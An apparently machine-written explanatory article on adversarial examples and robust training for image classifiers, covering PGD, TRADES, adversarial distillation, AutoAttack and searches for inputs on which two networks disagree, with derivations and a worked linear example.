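# Adversarial examples found where two differently trained networks disagree, and training on them

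## What are adversarial examples, and how do robust and standard networks differ?

An adversarial example is an input, most often an image, that someone has altered slightly so that a neural network misclassifies it. The alteration can be too faint for a person to see, and the network often assigns high confidence to its wrong answer. A standard network, trained only on unaltered images, misclassifies almost every image under a competent attack. A robust network is trained to keep its answers correct under small alterations. On the usual benchmark, it classifies about half of the images correctly under attack, but it makes more mistakes than a standard network on unaltered images.

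The two networks can therefore give different answers to the same slightly altered image. A disagreement search looks for the alteration, within a fixed limit, that drives the two networks' outputs furthest apart. Researchers then train on these altered images. The best-known proposal, Adversarial Concurrent Training (2020), pairs a robust network with a standard one. Most later work pairs a small network with a larger robust network that supplies its training targets. Both approaches build on methods for attacking and training a single network.

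### Outputs, and how to compare them

An image classifier takes in pixel values and produces one number per class, its logit. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, z₂, … into probabilities that add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Most of the results below use CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. A network trained on it outputs a probability for each class and predicts the class with the highest probability.

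Training requires a loss, which measures how wrong an output is. The usual choice is cross-entropy, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the network assigns to the correct class y. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.01 when p_y is 0.99, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and 4.61 when it is 0.01.

Cross-entropy against a single correct class ignores how the remaining probability divides among the wrong ones. KL divergence compares two whole distributions, P and Q:

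KL(P‖Q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Suppose one network assigns an image probabilities of 99% cat and 1% dog (P), and a second assigns 50% to each (Q). KL(P‖Q) = 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.5), which is about 0.64. In the other order, KL(Q‖P) = 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.01), or about 1.61. The results differ because the first distribution sets the weights, so the dog class has a weight of 0.01 in the first calculation and 0.5 in the second. The divergence is zero only when the distributions are equal. If P puts all its probability on the correct class, KL(P‖Q) equals the cross-entropy of Q, so ordinary training is a special case of making one distribution closer to another.

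### The perturbation budget and PGD

An attack needs a limit on how much it can change an image, because otherwise it could replace the image entirely. The usual limit is on the maximum norm of the change, which means that every pixel value may change, but none by more than ε, the perturbation budget. On CIFAR-10, ε is usually 8/255, so each colour value can move up or down by at most eight of its 256 brightness levels.

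Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a simple reason why such small changes can fool a network. Take a weighted sum of n pixel values whose weights have average size m. If every pixel moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by εmn. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so with ε = 8/255 the sum grows by about 96m. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. Their fast gradient sign method applies this idea to a whole network in one step. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and moves every pixel by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign.

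A deep network is not one weighted sum, and a single large step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps instead. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack. Its update rule is

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

where θ stands for the network's weights, L for the loss, α for the step size and Π for the projection back into the budget. In order:

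1. Start from the clean image or, more often, from a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel value.
3. Move each value by α, up or down according to the sign of its gradient.
4. Clip any value that has left the budget back to its edge, then return to step 2.

The lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (Cagnetta, Oliveira and colleagues, 2023) suggest 40 steps of 2/255 for CIFAR-10. With those settings, a colour value that starts at level 100 and always moves upward reaches 108 after four steps. The fifth step takes it to 110, and the projection returns it to 108. L can be any differentiable function of the pixels, such as the cross-entropy or a distance between the outputs of two networks.

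PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation, because the loss has many separate peaks within the budget. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the peaks it reached had very similar heights. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, but this did not hold for networks in general.

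### Adversarial training and TRADES

The same search serves for defence. Adversarial training looks for the weights θ that minimise the average worst-case loss:

min over θ of E[ max over δ within the budget of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In practice, the inner maximization is an attack on the current network using a few steps of PGD on each image in the batch. The outer minimization is an ordinary training update on the altered images with their correct labels. These two steps alternate, so the perturbations change as the network does.

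Goodfellow and colleagues showed early on that the choice of perturbation used in training matters. On handwritten digits, one-step attacks caused an error rate of 89.4% in a standard network and 17.9% in one trained on the attacks. Training on random noise of the same maximum size left the error at 86.2% or above. Mądry and colleagues developed a multi-step version of training on attacks, which became the basis for most later robust networks. It is typically more than ten times slower than standard training, and they found that it needs considerably larger networks.

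Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the training objective into two terms. Their method, TRADES, adds a penalty to the cross-entropy on the clean image. The penalty is the largest difference between the network's clean and perturbed outputs for any perturbation within the budget. Because it compares a single network's outputs with each other, it needs no label. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) gives the penalty as KL(perturbed‖clean); Zhang and colleagues note that the two outputs can be swapped. The search for the largest difference has to start from a slightly displaced image, because at the clean image the two outputs are identical and the gradient is zero. When Zhang and colleagues raised the penalty's weight from 0.1 to 5 on CIFAR-10, accuracy under a 20-step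 PGD attack rose from 26.53% to 50.64%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 91.31% to 81.72%.

### Distillation and soft labels

In distillation, a "student" network is trained on targets supplied by an already trained "teacher" network. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) introduced the method under that name in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, as a way to compress a large model into a small one. The student learns to match the teacher's full probability distribution over the classes, called a soft label, whereas ordinary training uses only the correct class. For a picture of a BMW, the teacher might assign a small probability to "garbage truck" and a far smaller one to "carrot", and the student can learn something about how the classes relate from the ratio between the two.

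When Hinton and colleagues tested two networks on handwritten digits, the large one made 67 errors and the smaller one 146. The smaller network made 74 errors when it was also trained to match the large network's soft labels, which are the probabilities the large network assigned to each digit. They then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. After they corrected one bias value, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It had learned about 3s only from the small probabilities that the large network assigned to 3 on images of other digits.

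They divided the logits by a constant, the temperature, before the softmax to produce useful soft labels. A higher temperature spreads the probability more evenly and makes the small probabilities large enough to affect training.

Adversarial distillation applies the idea to robustness. The teacher is a large robust network, the student is usually small, and the student's training includes perturbed images with the teacher's probabilities as targets. This suits small networks, which Mądry and colleagues found gain less from adversarial training alone.

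### Measuring robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly without an attack, and robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under attack. Li, Liu and colleagues reported recent figures for both in *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples* (October 2026), which introduced the distillation method CGARD. For comparison, they also trained ResNet-18, a common image network of modest size, with the older methods. All attacks on CIFAR-10 used a budget of 8/255.

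| Training of ResNet-18 | Clean accuracy | Under 20-step PGD | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.28% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 82.50% | 51.53% | 48.04% |
| TRADES | 82.78% | 50.83% | 47.63% |

Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by almost 13 points and raises robust accuracy from zero to a little under 50%. The results in the two attack columns also differ by more than three points for both robust networks. An attack can show that an image is vulnerable but not that it is safe, so robust accuracy measured this way is an upper limit, and a weak attack makes a network look more robust than it is.

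Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* because testing with PGD had made many defences look more robust than they were. AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using cross-entropy and the other a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits. The third looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, searches at random and uses no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein tested 49 published networks without random components. Robust accuracy was lower than originally reported for all but one of them, and by more than ten percentage points for 13.

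The largest drops often result from gradient masking. A defence masks its gradients when they do not point usefully towards nearby adversarial examples, so PGD misses examples that still exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) lists several causes, including operations without a proper derivative and randomness inside the network. Overconfidence can also mask gradients. The gradient of the cross-entropy is a sum in which every term has a factor of either p_y − 1 or the probability of a wrong class. When p_y is almost exactly 1, all of these factors are almost 0, and the computer rounds the gradient to zero. Multiplying all the logits by a large constant produces this effect without changing the predicted class for any input.

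Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 network of this sort. Its accuracy was 79.67% under their version of PGD with cross-entropy loss but 40.22% under AutoAttack, and dividing its logits by a constant made plain PGD far more effective. Another defence fell from 89.48% under the same cross-entropy attack to 0.00% under AutoAttack. Adversarial training held up much better, with the network of Mądry and colleagues falling only from 47.04% to 44.04%.

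Masking is still a problem. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) calls it one of the most common reasons why a defence looks effective and then breaks. Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as a minimum test, not as the strongest possible attack, and it still has that role. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes its popularity as a benchmark to its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and variety of attacks.

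### Why robustness costs accuracy

The most influential explanation is that standard and robust networks rely on different features. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a two-class problem with one strong feature, which matches the label 95% of the time, and many weak features, each barely correlated with the label. Averaging the weak features gives more than 99% accuracy, so standard training produces a classifier that relies on them. But a perturbation that is tiny compared with the strong feature can reverse the correlation of every weak feature at once. They proved that on this data any classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy. A robust classifier has to rely on the strong feature instead, which gives only 95% accuracy.

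The proof covers data built to have this property, which photographs may not have. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) disputes that the trade-off is inevitable. As *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) summarises the argument, images of different classes in the common datasets lie far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust at the usual budgets. If so, the trade-off comes from training methods, not the data. Nobody has yet trained a network that closes the gap. Of the nine robust ResNet-18 networks that Li and colleagues compared on CIFAR-10 in 2026, the best reached 84.28% accuracy on clean images, 11 points below the standard network.

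The feature account is still the majority position. *Natural Jammers* (2026) describes the view that non-robust features are spurious shortcuts as prevailing, but notes a 2023 objection that these features are useful only under supervised training. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, accept the feature account but consider it incomplete. They trained four more copies of each attacked network from different random starting weights and measured how far a successful perturbation shifted the copies' average output. If that output barely changes, the perturbation probably exploits a quirk of one particular set of weights, which they call an adversarial bug, rather than a feature of the data.

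One possible cut-off is a shift of less than a tenth of the usual distance between clean images of the two classes. On a standard network, 39.6% of successful attacks fell below this cut-off at a budget of 3/255, but only 0.2% did at 8/255. On an adversarially trained network, 36.6% still fell below it at 8/255. At the commonly used budget of 8/255, therefore, attacks on a standard network work almost entirely through features that other standard networks also use, while more than a third of successful attacks on a robust network appear to depend on weaknesses specific to that network.

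## How does searching for disagreement differ from attacking one network?

An attack on one network looks for an input that the network gets wrong, while a disagreement search looks only for an input on which two networks' outputs differ. The outputs can differ a great deal while both answers are right. Both searches can use the same PGD steps within the same budget, but PGD maximises a different function in each. The formula for that function is a better guide to the kind of search than its description. For example, the search in Adversarial Concurrent Training is described as a search for disagreement, but its formula is that of an attack on the robust network alone.

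### Three objectives

Let G be the network that should become robust, and let F be the reference network. F is a standard network in Adversarial Concurrent Training and a robust teacher in distillation. As before, x is the clean image, y is its correct label and δ is a perturbation within the budget.

The single-network attack chooses δ to maximise

CE(G(x+δ), y)

where CE is the cross-entropy. This is the attack inside ordinary adversarial training, and F plays no part in it.

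The fixed-target search maximises

KL(F(x) ‖ G(x+δ))

F receives only the clean image, so its output probabilities stay the same at every step while the search moves G's output away from them. The TRADES penalty is the special case in which G's own output on the clean image, G(x), replaces F(x).

The same-input search maximises

KL(G(x+δ) ‖ F(x+δ))

Both networks receive the perturbed image, so both outputs change. The formula for disagreement does not include the correct label, so maximising it does not specifically push either network towards a wrong answer.

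*Adversarial Concurrent Training* (Arani, Sarfraz and Zonooz, 2020) combines the fixed-target search with an ordinary attack. RSLAD, a distillation method from 2021, uses the fixed-target search with a robust teacher's output on the clean image as the target. AdaAD, introduced in *Boosting Accuracy and Robustness of Student Models via Adaptive Adversarial Distillation* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), replaces the fixed-target search with the same-input search. *AdvFunMatch* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) uses almost the same search, and *MMARD* (2025) uses it too.

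These works order the two distributions in the divergence differently. Huang and colleagues put the student first and Wu and colleagues put the teacher first, while Lee and Chung (2025), in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, list AdaAD's objective with the teacher first. In either order, the divergence is largest where the first network gives substantial probability to a class that the second considers very unlikely. In CGARD, Li and colleagues average the divergences from both orders.

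*Verifying Generalization in Deep Learning* (2023) describes a similar search outside distillation, for pairs of networks that each output a single number. The search starts in the middle of the allowed input range, follows the gradient of the difference between the two outputs, and clips any coordinate that leaves the range. *Verification-Aided Deep Ensemble Selection* (2022) instead searches for inputs that fool both networks at once. Standard gradient attacks target one network, so the method maximises the sum of the two networks' attack losses. A change that raises both losses also raises their sum, but would largely cancel out in a difference.

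The fixed-target and same-input searches would be identical if no perturbation within the budget changed F's output. Huang and colleagues note that they coincide when the budget is zero. With a nonzero budget, the difference between them depends on how much F's output can change. A robust teacher's output changes moderately within 8/255, but a perturbation of that size can completely reverse a standard network's answer. The choice of search should therefore matter far more when F is a standard network, and results from teacher–student pairs may not hold in that case.

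### The same-input search step by step

1. Start from the clean image plus a small random displacement. Li and colleagues use Gaussian noise scaled by 0.001.
2. Run both networks on the current image and compute the divergence D between their outputs.
3. Compute the gradient of D with respect to each pixel value, going back through both networks.
4. Take a PGD step that raises D, clip the result to the budget and the valid pixel range, and return to step 2. AdaAD takes ten steps of 2/255.

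Training then updates the student to reduce the divergence at the image found, while the teacher stays fixed.

Step 3 is where the search departs from an ordinary attack. Write gᵢ and fᵢ for the probabilities that G and F assign to class i, and J for the table of derivatives of a network's logits with respect to the pixels. For D = KL(G ‖ F), the chain rule gives

∇D = J_Gᵀ a + J_Fᵀ b, with aᵢ = gᵢ (log(gᵢ/fᵢ) − D) and bᵢ = fᵢ − gᵢ

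The first term is the change in D from moving G's output, and the second is the change from moving F's. Each is a network's sensitivity to the pixels multiplied by a measure of the current mismatch between the networks. If one network's logits change much faster than the other's, its term will usually dominate the step.

A programmer can delete the second term with one instruction that tells the software to treat F's output as a constant. F still runs on every new image, but the gradient no longer includes how F's output changes with the image. If the divergence is KL(F ‖ G), each step becomes an attack on G alone, with F's latest output as a soft label. *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (2026) derives the same result for language models. When the teacher's output is held constant, the KL divergence is a cross-entropy minus a constant, and its gradient with respect to the student's logits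 is the student's probabilities minus the teacher's.

The argument for training on the image found depends on it being the one within the budget where the two networks' outputs diverge most. If the outputs are close there, they are at least as close everywhere else within the budget. Huang and colleagues therefore describe the divergence they find as an approximate upper bound, but it is a lower estimate, because PGD can stop short of the true maximum and can never exceed it. A poor search, including one without F's gradient, can miss larger mismatches.

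### Why the fixed-target search is an attack on one network

The perturbations in Adversarial Concurrent Training maximise a weighted sum of the ordinary attack and the fixed-target search:

(1−α)·CE(G(x+δ), y) + α·KL(F(x) ‖ G(x+δ))

Here α is a mixing weight between 0 and 1, unrelated to the step size in PGD. Arani and colleagues set it to 0.9 for most of their experiments and to 0.5 on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. They describe the search as finding regions of the input space where the two models differ most.

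A short derivation shows what the formula does. Let gᵢ be G's probabilities on the perturbed image and fᵢ be F's on the clean one. Splitting the logarithm in the KL divergence gives

KL(F(x) ‖ G(x+δ)) = Σᵢ fᵢ log fᵢ − Σᵢ fᵢ log gᵢ

The first sum depends only on the clean image, so it is constant during the search. It equals −H(F(x)), where H is the entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The second sum, with its minus sign, is the cross-entropy of G's output against the soft label F(x). Since the ordinary attack's loss is also a cross-entropy, −Σᵢ yᵢ log gᵢ, the two combine:

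(1−α)·CE(G(x+δ), y) + α·KL(F(x) ‖ G(x+δ)) = CE(G(x+δ), m) − α·H(F(x))

with the mixed label

m = (1−α)·y + α·F(x)

Subtracting a constant does not change which δ is best, so the search is exactly an attack on G with the label m in place of y. F supplies part of the label, but no gradient passes through F, and the search never runs F on the perturbed image.

The identity was already known in distillation, where it describes training. Yuan, Tay and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation via Label Smoothing Regularization*, derived it to show that a teacher's targets act like smoothed labels. Kobyzev, Jafari and colleagues (2022) state it in the same form in *Do we need Label Regularization to Fine-tune Pre-trained Language Models?* In both papers, the identity requires a distillation temperature of 1, which Arani and colleagues' formula uses. The identity also holds for an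 attack, as long as F's output does not depend on δ.

Suppose the correct class is cat, F gives the clean image 95% cat and 5% dog, and α is 0.9. The mixed label is then 95.5% cat and 4.5% dog. If G gives a perturbed image 60% cat and 40% dog, the ordinary loss is 0.511 and the KL divergence is 0.333, so the weighted sum is 0.1 × 0.511 + 0.9 × 0.333 = 0.350. The cross-entropy against the mixed label is 0.529, and subtracting the constant α·H(F(x)), which is 0.179, also gives 0.350.

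When F is confident and right, as a standard network usually is on its own training images, the mixed label is almost the same as the correct one. The perturbation should then be close to the ordinary attack on G, with F only slightly affecting which mistakes the perturbation pushes G toward. For an image of a cat, moving G's probability from cat to dog raises the loss a little less than moving it to truck, because the mixed label already gives dog some probability.

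When F is wrong, the search can do the opposite of an attack and make G more confident in the correct answer. If F gives the cat image 5% cat and 95% dog, the mixed label is 14.5% cat. G's 60% for cat is already above that, so the search increases the mismatch by raising it further. This should be rare late in training but may be common at the start, since the two networks learn together from scratch.

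The identity applies only to the search. In Arani and colleagues' training step, each network learns from the other's outputs, so their method still differs from ordinary adversarial training.

The same method appears in a patent application, *Method for Training a Robust Deep Neural Network Model* (2021), with the KL divergence in the other order, KL(G(x+δ) ‖ F(x)). This breaks the exact identity. Expanding it gives

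KL(G(x+δ) ‖ F(x)) = −H(G(x+δ)) − Σᵢ gᵢ log fᵢ

The entropy term is now G's entropy, so it changes during the search. Maximising the expression favours a confident, low-entropy output from G on the class to which F assigns the lowest probability. A class with a probability of one in a million under F contributes up to 13.8 to the second term. The search may therefore find different mistakes from an ordinary attack. However, F's output is still constant, and the gradient still passes only through G.

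The application claims that both models help generate the examples and that this makes the perturbations more varied. But under its formula, F can affect the perturbation only through its prediction on the clean image. The application and the 2020 paper report the same average accuracies, so the results do not show which order the experiments used.

It makes sense to keep F on the clean image in this pairing because a standard network is usually right there and usually wrong under attack. F(x) is therefore a far better training target than F(x+δ), and Arani and colleagues describe it as a noise-free reference. The choice is less clear with a robust teacher. Huang and colleagues argue that using one fixed target for every point within the budget teaches the student to be too uniform, and that the teacher's output at x+δ is a better estimate of the right answer there. This second claim depends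 on the teacher being reliable at x+δ, and they accept that it sometimes is not.

### A linear example

An image with only two pixel values is enough to compare the searches. Let x = (0.5, 0.1), let the budget be 0.25, and let each network classify by the sign of a weighted sum. G has weights (1, 0) and F has weights (1, 3), so their scores are

G: x₁
F: x₁ + 3x₂

The correct class is positive. The first value is a strong feature, whose sign no perturbation within the budget can reverse. The second is a weak feature that only F uses, and a perturbation within the budget can reverse its sign. Both networks classify the clean input correctly, with scores of 0.5 for G and 0.8 for F. Applying the softmax to a score s and a fixed 0 for the negative class gives the positive class a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), so a KL divergence can be computed.

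| Search | Image found | Score of G | Score of F | Gap | KL(G ‖ F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean image) | (0.5, 0.1) | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.010 |
| Attack on G | (0.25, 0.1) | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.3 | 0.011 |
| Attack on F | (0.25, −0.15) | 0.25 | −0.2 | 0.45 | 0.025 |
| Fixed-target search | (0.25, 0.1) | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.3 | 0.011 |
| Same-input search | (0.25, 0.35) | 0.25 | 1.3 | 1.05 | 0.125 |
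| Same-input search without F's gradient | (0.25, 0.1) | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.3 | 0.011 |

The attack on G lowers the first value as far as it can, which halves G's score but does not change its answer. The attack on F lowers both values and flips F's score from 0.8 to −0.2.

The fixed-target search finds the same image as the attack on G. Its target is F's output on the clean image, a 69% probability for the positive class, while G starts at 62%. The search therefore moves G further from the target by lowering G's score, and only changes to the first value can do that. F's large weight on the second value slightly affects the target but not the direction of the search.

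The same-input search instead mainly changes x₂, because F's score minus G's is 3x₂ and x₁ cancels. Any feature that the two networks use in the same way has no effect on this difference, however important it is to both. For the KL divergence, the cancellation is only approximate because the softmax is not linear, and the small remainder is why the search also lowers x₁.

Raising x₂ from 0.1 to 0.35 increases the gap to its maximum of 1.05. The entire increase comes from F, because G ignores x₂. Within the budget, a perturbation can change G's score by at most 0.25 and F's by as much as 1.0. When two networks differ this much in sensitivity, the more fragile one will largely determine where the search goes. This is likely when a standard network is paired with a robust one, while a robust teacher and an already fairly robust student are more evenly matched.

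The gap is also largest at an image that both networks classify correctly. F has become very confident in the correct answer there, with a score of 1.3, while G is only mildly confident. The KL divergence is five times as large as at the image where the two labels differ. A search for the greatest divergence can therefore find an image that both networks label the same way but with different confidence.

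The result also depends on the starting point, because the gap can grow in either direction from x₂ = 0 and the search climbs whichever side it starts on. If it began at a random point within the budget, x₂ would be negative 30% of the time. In those cases the search would end at the smaller peak, (0.25, −0.15), where the labels do differ.

Without F's gradient, the search barely widens the gap between the two scores. G's score is below F's, so the search lowers x₁ to reduce G's score further. But F also depends on x₁, so F's score falls by the same amount and the gap stays at 0.3. F's gradient would have shown that lowering x₁ moves both scores together and that changing x₂ moves only one.

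### Searching for different labels

An objective meant to find images that the two networks label differently has to reward different labels. One simple change is to keep the sign of the gap by maximising G's score minus F's. This moves x₂ down to −0.15, where G leads by 0.45. It is still not enough, because x₁ cancels as before. If x₁ stays at 0.5, G scores 0.5 and F scores 0.05, and both networks are right.

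*Agree to Disagree* (2022), which is about training sets of networks that differ from one another, gives an objective that avoids this problem. For two classes, it maximises the probability that the networks would give opposite labels if each drew its label at random from its own output:

p_G(positive)·p_F(negative) + p_G(negative)·p_F(positive)

This quantity exceeds 50% exactly when the two networks predict different labels. In the linear example it is 45.3% on the clean image, 46.4% where the same-input search ends, and 50.6% at (0.25, −0.15), where G is right and F is wrong. PGD reaches (0.25, −0.15) from the clean image because lowering either value always increases the objective. The ordinary attack on G reaches 48.3%, which is closer to 50% than the value at the point of greatest KL divergence.

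In this example, the attack on F finds the same disagreement. This is likely to be common when F is a standard network and G a robust one, because a perturbation that fools F will often leave G's answer unchanged. The objective in *Agree to Disagree* also allows the reverse, with F right and G wrong. A search can be restricted to one particular outcome. *Verification-Aided Deep Ensemble Selection* includes a search that requires a chosen label from each network, and another for images that both networks get wrong. The search for shared errors would fail in this example, since no perturbation within the budget fools G.

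Finding a disagreement does not necessarily reveal much. *Agree to Disagree* reports that its search works in a two-dimensional example but is not useful for deep networks with complex inputs. Such networks are so sensitive to small perturbations that some perturbation within the budget nearly always makes them disagree. This is less of a problem when one network, G, is robust, because its answer is much harder to change.

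### What the search finds in trained networks

Wu and colleagues illustrate the same effects in image classifiers, with a robust teacher and a student. They perturbed one image in two ways. An ordinary attack on the student moved both networks' outputs away from the correct class, but the two outputs still largely matched. The same-input search, which they call a search for "mismatched examples", drove the two outputs apart.

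The ordinary attack had evidently used something that both networks relied on, like x₁ in the linear example. This shows that an image can fool the student without exposing any disagreement with its teacher, but one image does not show how often this happens. The student also learns to imitate the teacher, so the two are likely to share more weaknesses than a standard and a robust network do.

Wu and colleagues also measured the divergence between teacher and student on several kinds of perturbed image. The same-input search produced substantially more divergence when the gradient passed through the teacher than when they cut it off. With the teacher's gradient, two large steps of 8/255 produced more divergence than ten ordinary attack steps or ten steps of RSLAD's fixed-target search. They also trained students on each kind of image, and the students trained on images found with the teacher's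 gradient were more robust.

Wu and colleagues' explanation is that the target changes during a same-input search. The teacher's output changes at every step and its gradient predicts how, whereas in a fixed-target search the output never changes, so its gradient would be zero. This is a general property of the objective, so it should also hold for a standard reference network. The effect may be larger there because a standard network's output changes faster, but they did not test such a pair.

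Huang and colleagues note that the points this search finds are not necessarily adversarial, which they see as an advantage. A larger perturbation budget gives the search more places to compare the networks on the same input, whereas it makes attacks against a fixed label ever harder, and a small student cannot learn to resist them. They trained students with budgets of up to 32/255, four times the usual limit.

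### The cost of using both networks

A gradient through the reference network requires a forward and a backward pass through it at every step, and a teacher is often much larger than its student. A two-step same-input search costs two passes through each network, while an ordinary ten-step attack costs ten through the student. The same-input search is therefore cheaper only if a pass through the teacher costs less than four times as much as one through the student. Wu and colleagues' timings fit this calculation:

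| Teacher and student | Ordinary attack, ten steps | Fixed-target search, ten steps | Same-input search, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 and ResNet-18 | 56 s | 70 s | 94 s |
| ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2 | 98 s | 100 s | 35 s |

The times cover generating perturbations for one pass through the training set. WideResNet-28-10 is a large network, and MobileNetV2 is a small one designed for phones.

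With ten steps, the search takes considerable time and memory. On one graphics card, Lee and Chung completed 10.93 training passes per hour with RSLAD but only 1.23 with AdaAD, which also needed nearly six times as much memory. To speed up training, they compute the teacher's logits on the clean image once, together with the gradient of the correct class's logit. At each step they estimate that logit at the perturbed image by assuming that it changes linearly, and leave the other logits at their clean values. This approximation raised the speed to 4.83 passes per hour.

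The approximation lies between the two kinds of search. If the correction has a weight of zero, the teacher's output is treated as constant and the search has a fixed target. With the correction, the search partly accounts for how the teacher's output will change. Lee and Chung justify the straight-line assumption by observing that adversarially trained networks behave almost linearly near an image. That supports using the assumption with a robust teacher, but not with a standard network as the reference.

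In 2026, Li and colleagues changed the search differently, giving each network its own perturbed image. Their method, CGARD, perturbs one image to make the student's output differ from the teacher's, and the other to make the teacher's output differ from the student's. After each step, it resets the teacher's image if the teacher's cross-entropy is higher on it than on the clean image, so the teacher never becomes less confident in the correct class than it was at the start.

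The cancellation disappears when each network gets its own image. In the linear example, with F as the teacher, x₁ can then differ between the two networks, so G's score can fall to 0.25 while F's rises to 1.8, and the largest gap grows from 1.05 to 1.55. But because the two outputs now come from different images, a large gap no longer means that the networks disagree about any single image.

Li and colleagues compared this joint search with one that chose the teacher's image first, fixed the teacher's output there, and then ran a fixed-target search against the student. The joint search gave a student with higher accuracy under AutoAttack (52.46% against 51.01%) but lower clean accuracy (82.96% against 84.25%).

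## What do the regions of disagreement look like?

A classifier divides the space of all possible images into regions, one for each class. Its decision boundary is the surface on which the two most probable classes tie. A CIFAR-10 image is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, and the boundary has one dimension fewer, as a line does in a plane. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) explains that with more than two classes, the boundary is made up of pieces, each lying between two classes.

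The region of disagreement is the space between the two networks' decision boundaries. In the linear example, it consists of the two wedges between the lines x₁ = 0 and x₁ + 3x₂ = 0.

*A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (2026) uses a similar idea for a single network. Its "adversarial volume" is the space between the network's boundary and a perfect classifier's boundary, which runs midway between the classes. A perturbation smaller than half the distance between classes cannot cross the perfect boundary, so if it causes a mistake, the perturbed image lies in this volume. Replacing the perfect classifier with a second network turns the volume into the region where the two networks disagree. At least one network is wrong at every point in this region, but the region excludes points where both make the same mistake.

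### Which images can reach the region

For an image that both networks classify correctly, let r_F and r_G be its distances from the decision boundaries of the standard network F and the robust network G, measured by the largest change to any pixel value. A perturbation smaller than both distances changes neither prediction. Just past the nearer boundary, only one prediction has changed, so a perturbation of size up to ε can produce a disagreement once ε exceeds the smaller of r_F and r_G, unless both boundaries pass through exactly the same nearest point.

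When F is a standard network, this condition almost always holds. In tests by Li and colleagues, AutoAttack reduced a standard ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to zero, so r_F was at most 8/255 for the 95.28% of test images it classified correctly without an attack. For each of these images, either the robust network already gives a different answer on the clean image or some perturbation within the budget makes the two networks disagree. The adversarially trained network from the same tests had a clean accuracy of 82.50%, so at least 12.78% of test images (95.28% minus 82.50%) need no perturbation.

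A disagreement is thus almost guaranteed to exist, but which network can be wrong depends on the image. AutoAttack found no perturbation that fooled the adversarially trained network on 48% of the images. If none exists within the perturbation budget, the standard network is wrong in every disagreement within that budget on those images. On the other images, the adversarially trained network can be wrong too.

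Adversarial training creates this asymmetry by moving the decision boundary away from the data. *RDI* (2025) compared standard and adversarially trained networks on five image datasets and attributed the adversarially trained networks' higher robustness scores to this greater distance. But it scored each network separately, so the scores do not measure the space between two networks' decision boundaries.

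Arani and colleagues used an attack that searches for the smallest perturbation that fools each robust ResNet-18. The perturbations it found averaged 9.6/255 after adversarial training with PGD, 10.9/255 after TRADES and 11.4/255 after Adversarial Concurrent Training. These figures are upper limits on the distance to the boundary, because smaller successful perturbations may exist, so on average the boundary of these networks is at most slightly beyond the usual budget of 8/255.

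### The drawing of two boundaries

Arani and colleagues illustrate their method with a schematic drawing of a two-class problem, which is not based on measurements of trained networks. It shows the boundaries of F and G, with a circle around each example marking the perturbation budget. Arrows in the circles show perturbations towards places where the networks disagree. Training then brings the boundaries together and pushes both away from the examples. The drawing represents the region of disagreement correctly, but it does not match the search that the method runs.

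The arrows would point into the gap only if the search took both boundaries into account, but the search attacks only G, so it moves towards G's boundary. If it stops before reaching that boundary, G is still right, and the networks disagree only if the search happened to cross F's boundary on the way. If it crosses G's boundary, they disagree only if F has not made the same mistake.

In 3,072 dimensions, the shortest paths to the two boundaries can be almost at right angles. This problem is easy to miss in a flat drawing, where two curves that separate the same examples run roughly side by side, so an arrow towards the farther curve usually crosses the nearer one first. A limit on each pixel value also gives a cube rather than the circle in the drawing. The cube's corners are about 55 times (the square root of 3,072) as far from the centre as the middle of each face, and PGD tends to finish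 near a corner because it takes equal steps in every pixel value.

For the robust network, the increase from 9.6/255 to 11.4/255 supports the claim that training pushes the boundaries away, but TRADES achieves about three-quarters of that increase without a second network.

### Robust and non-robust features

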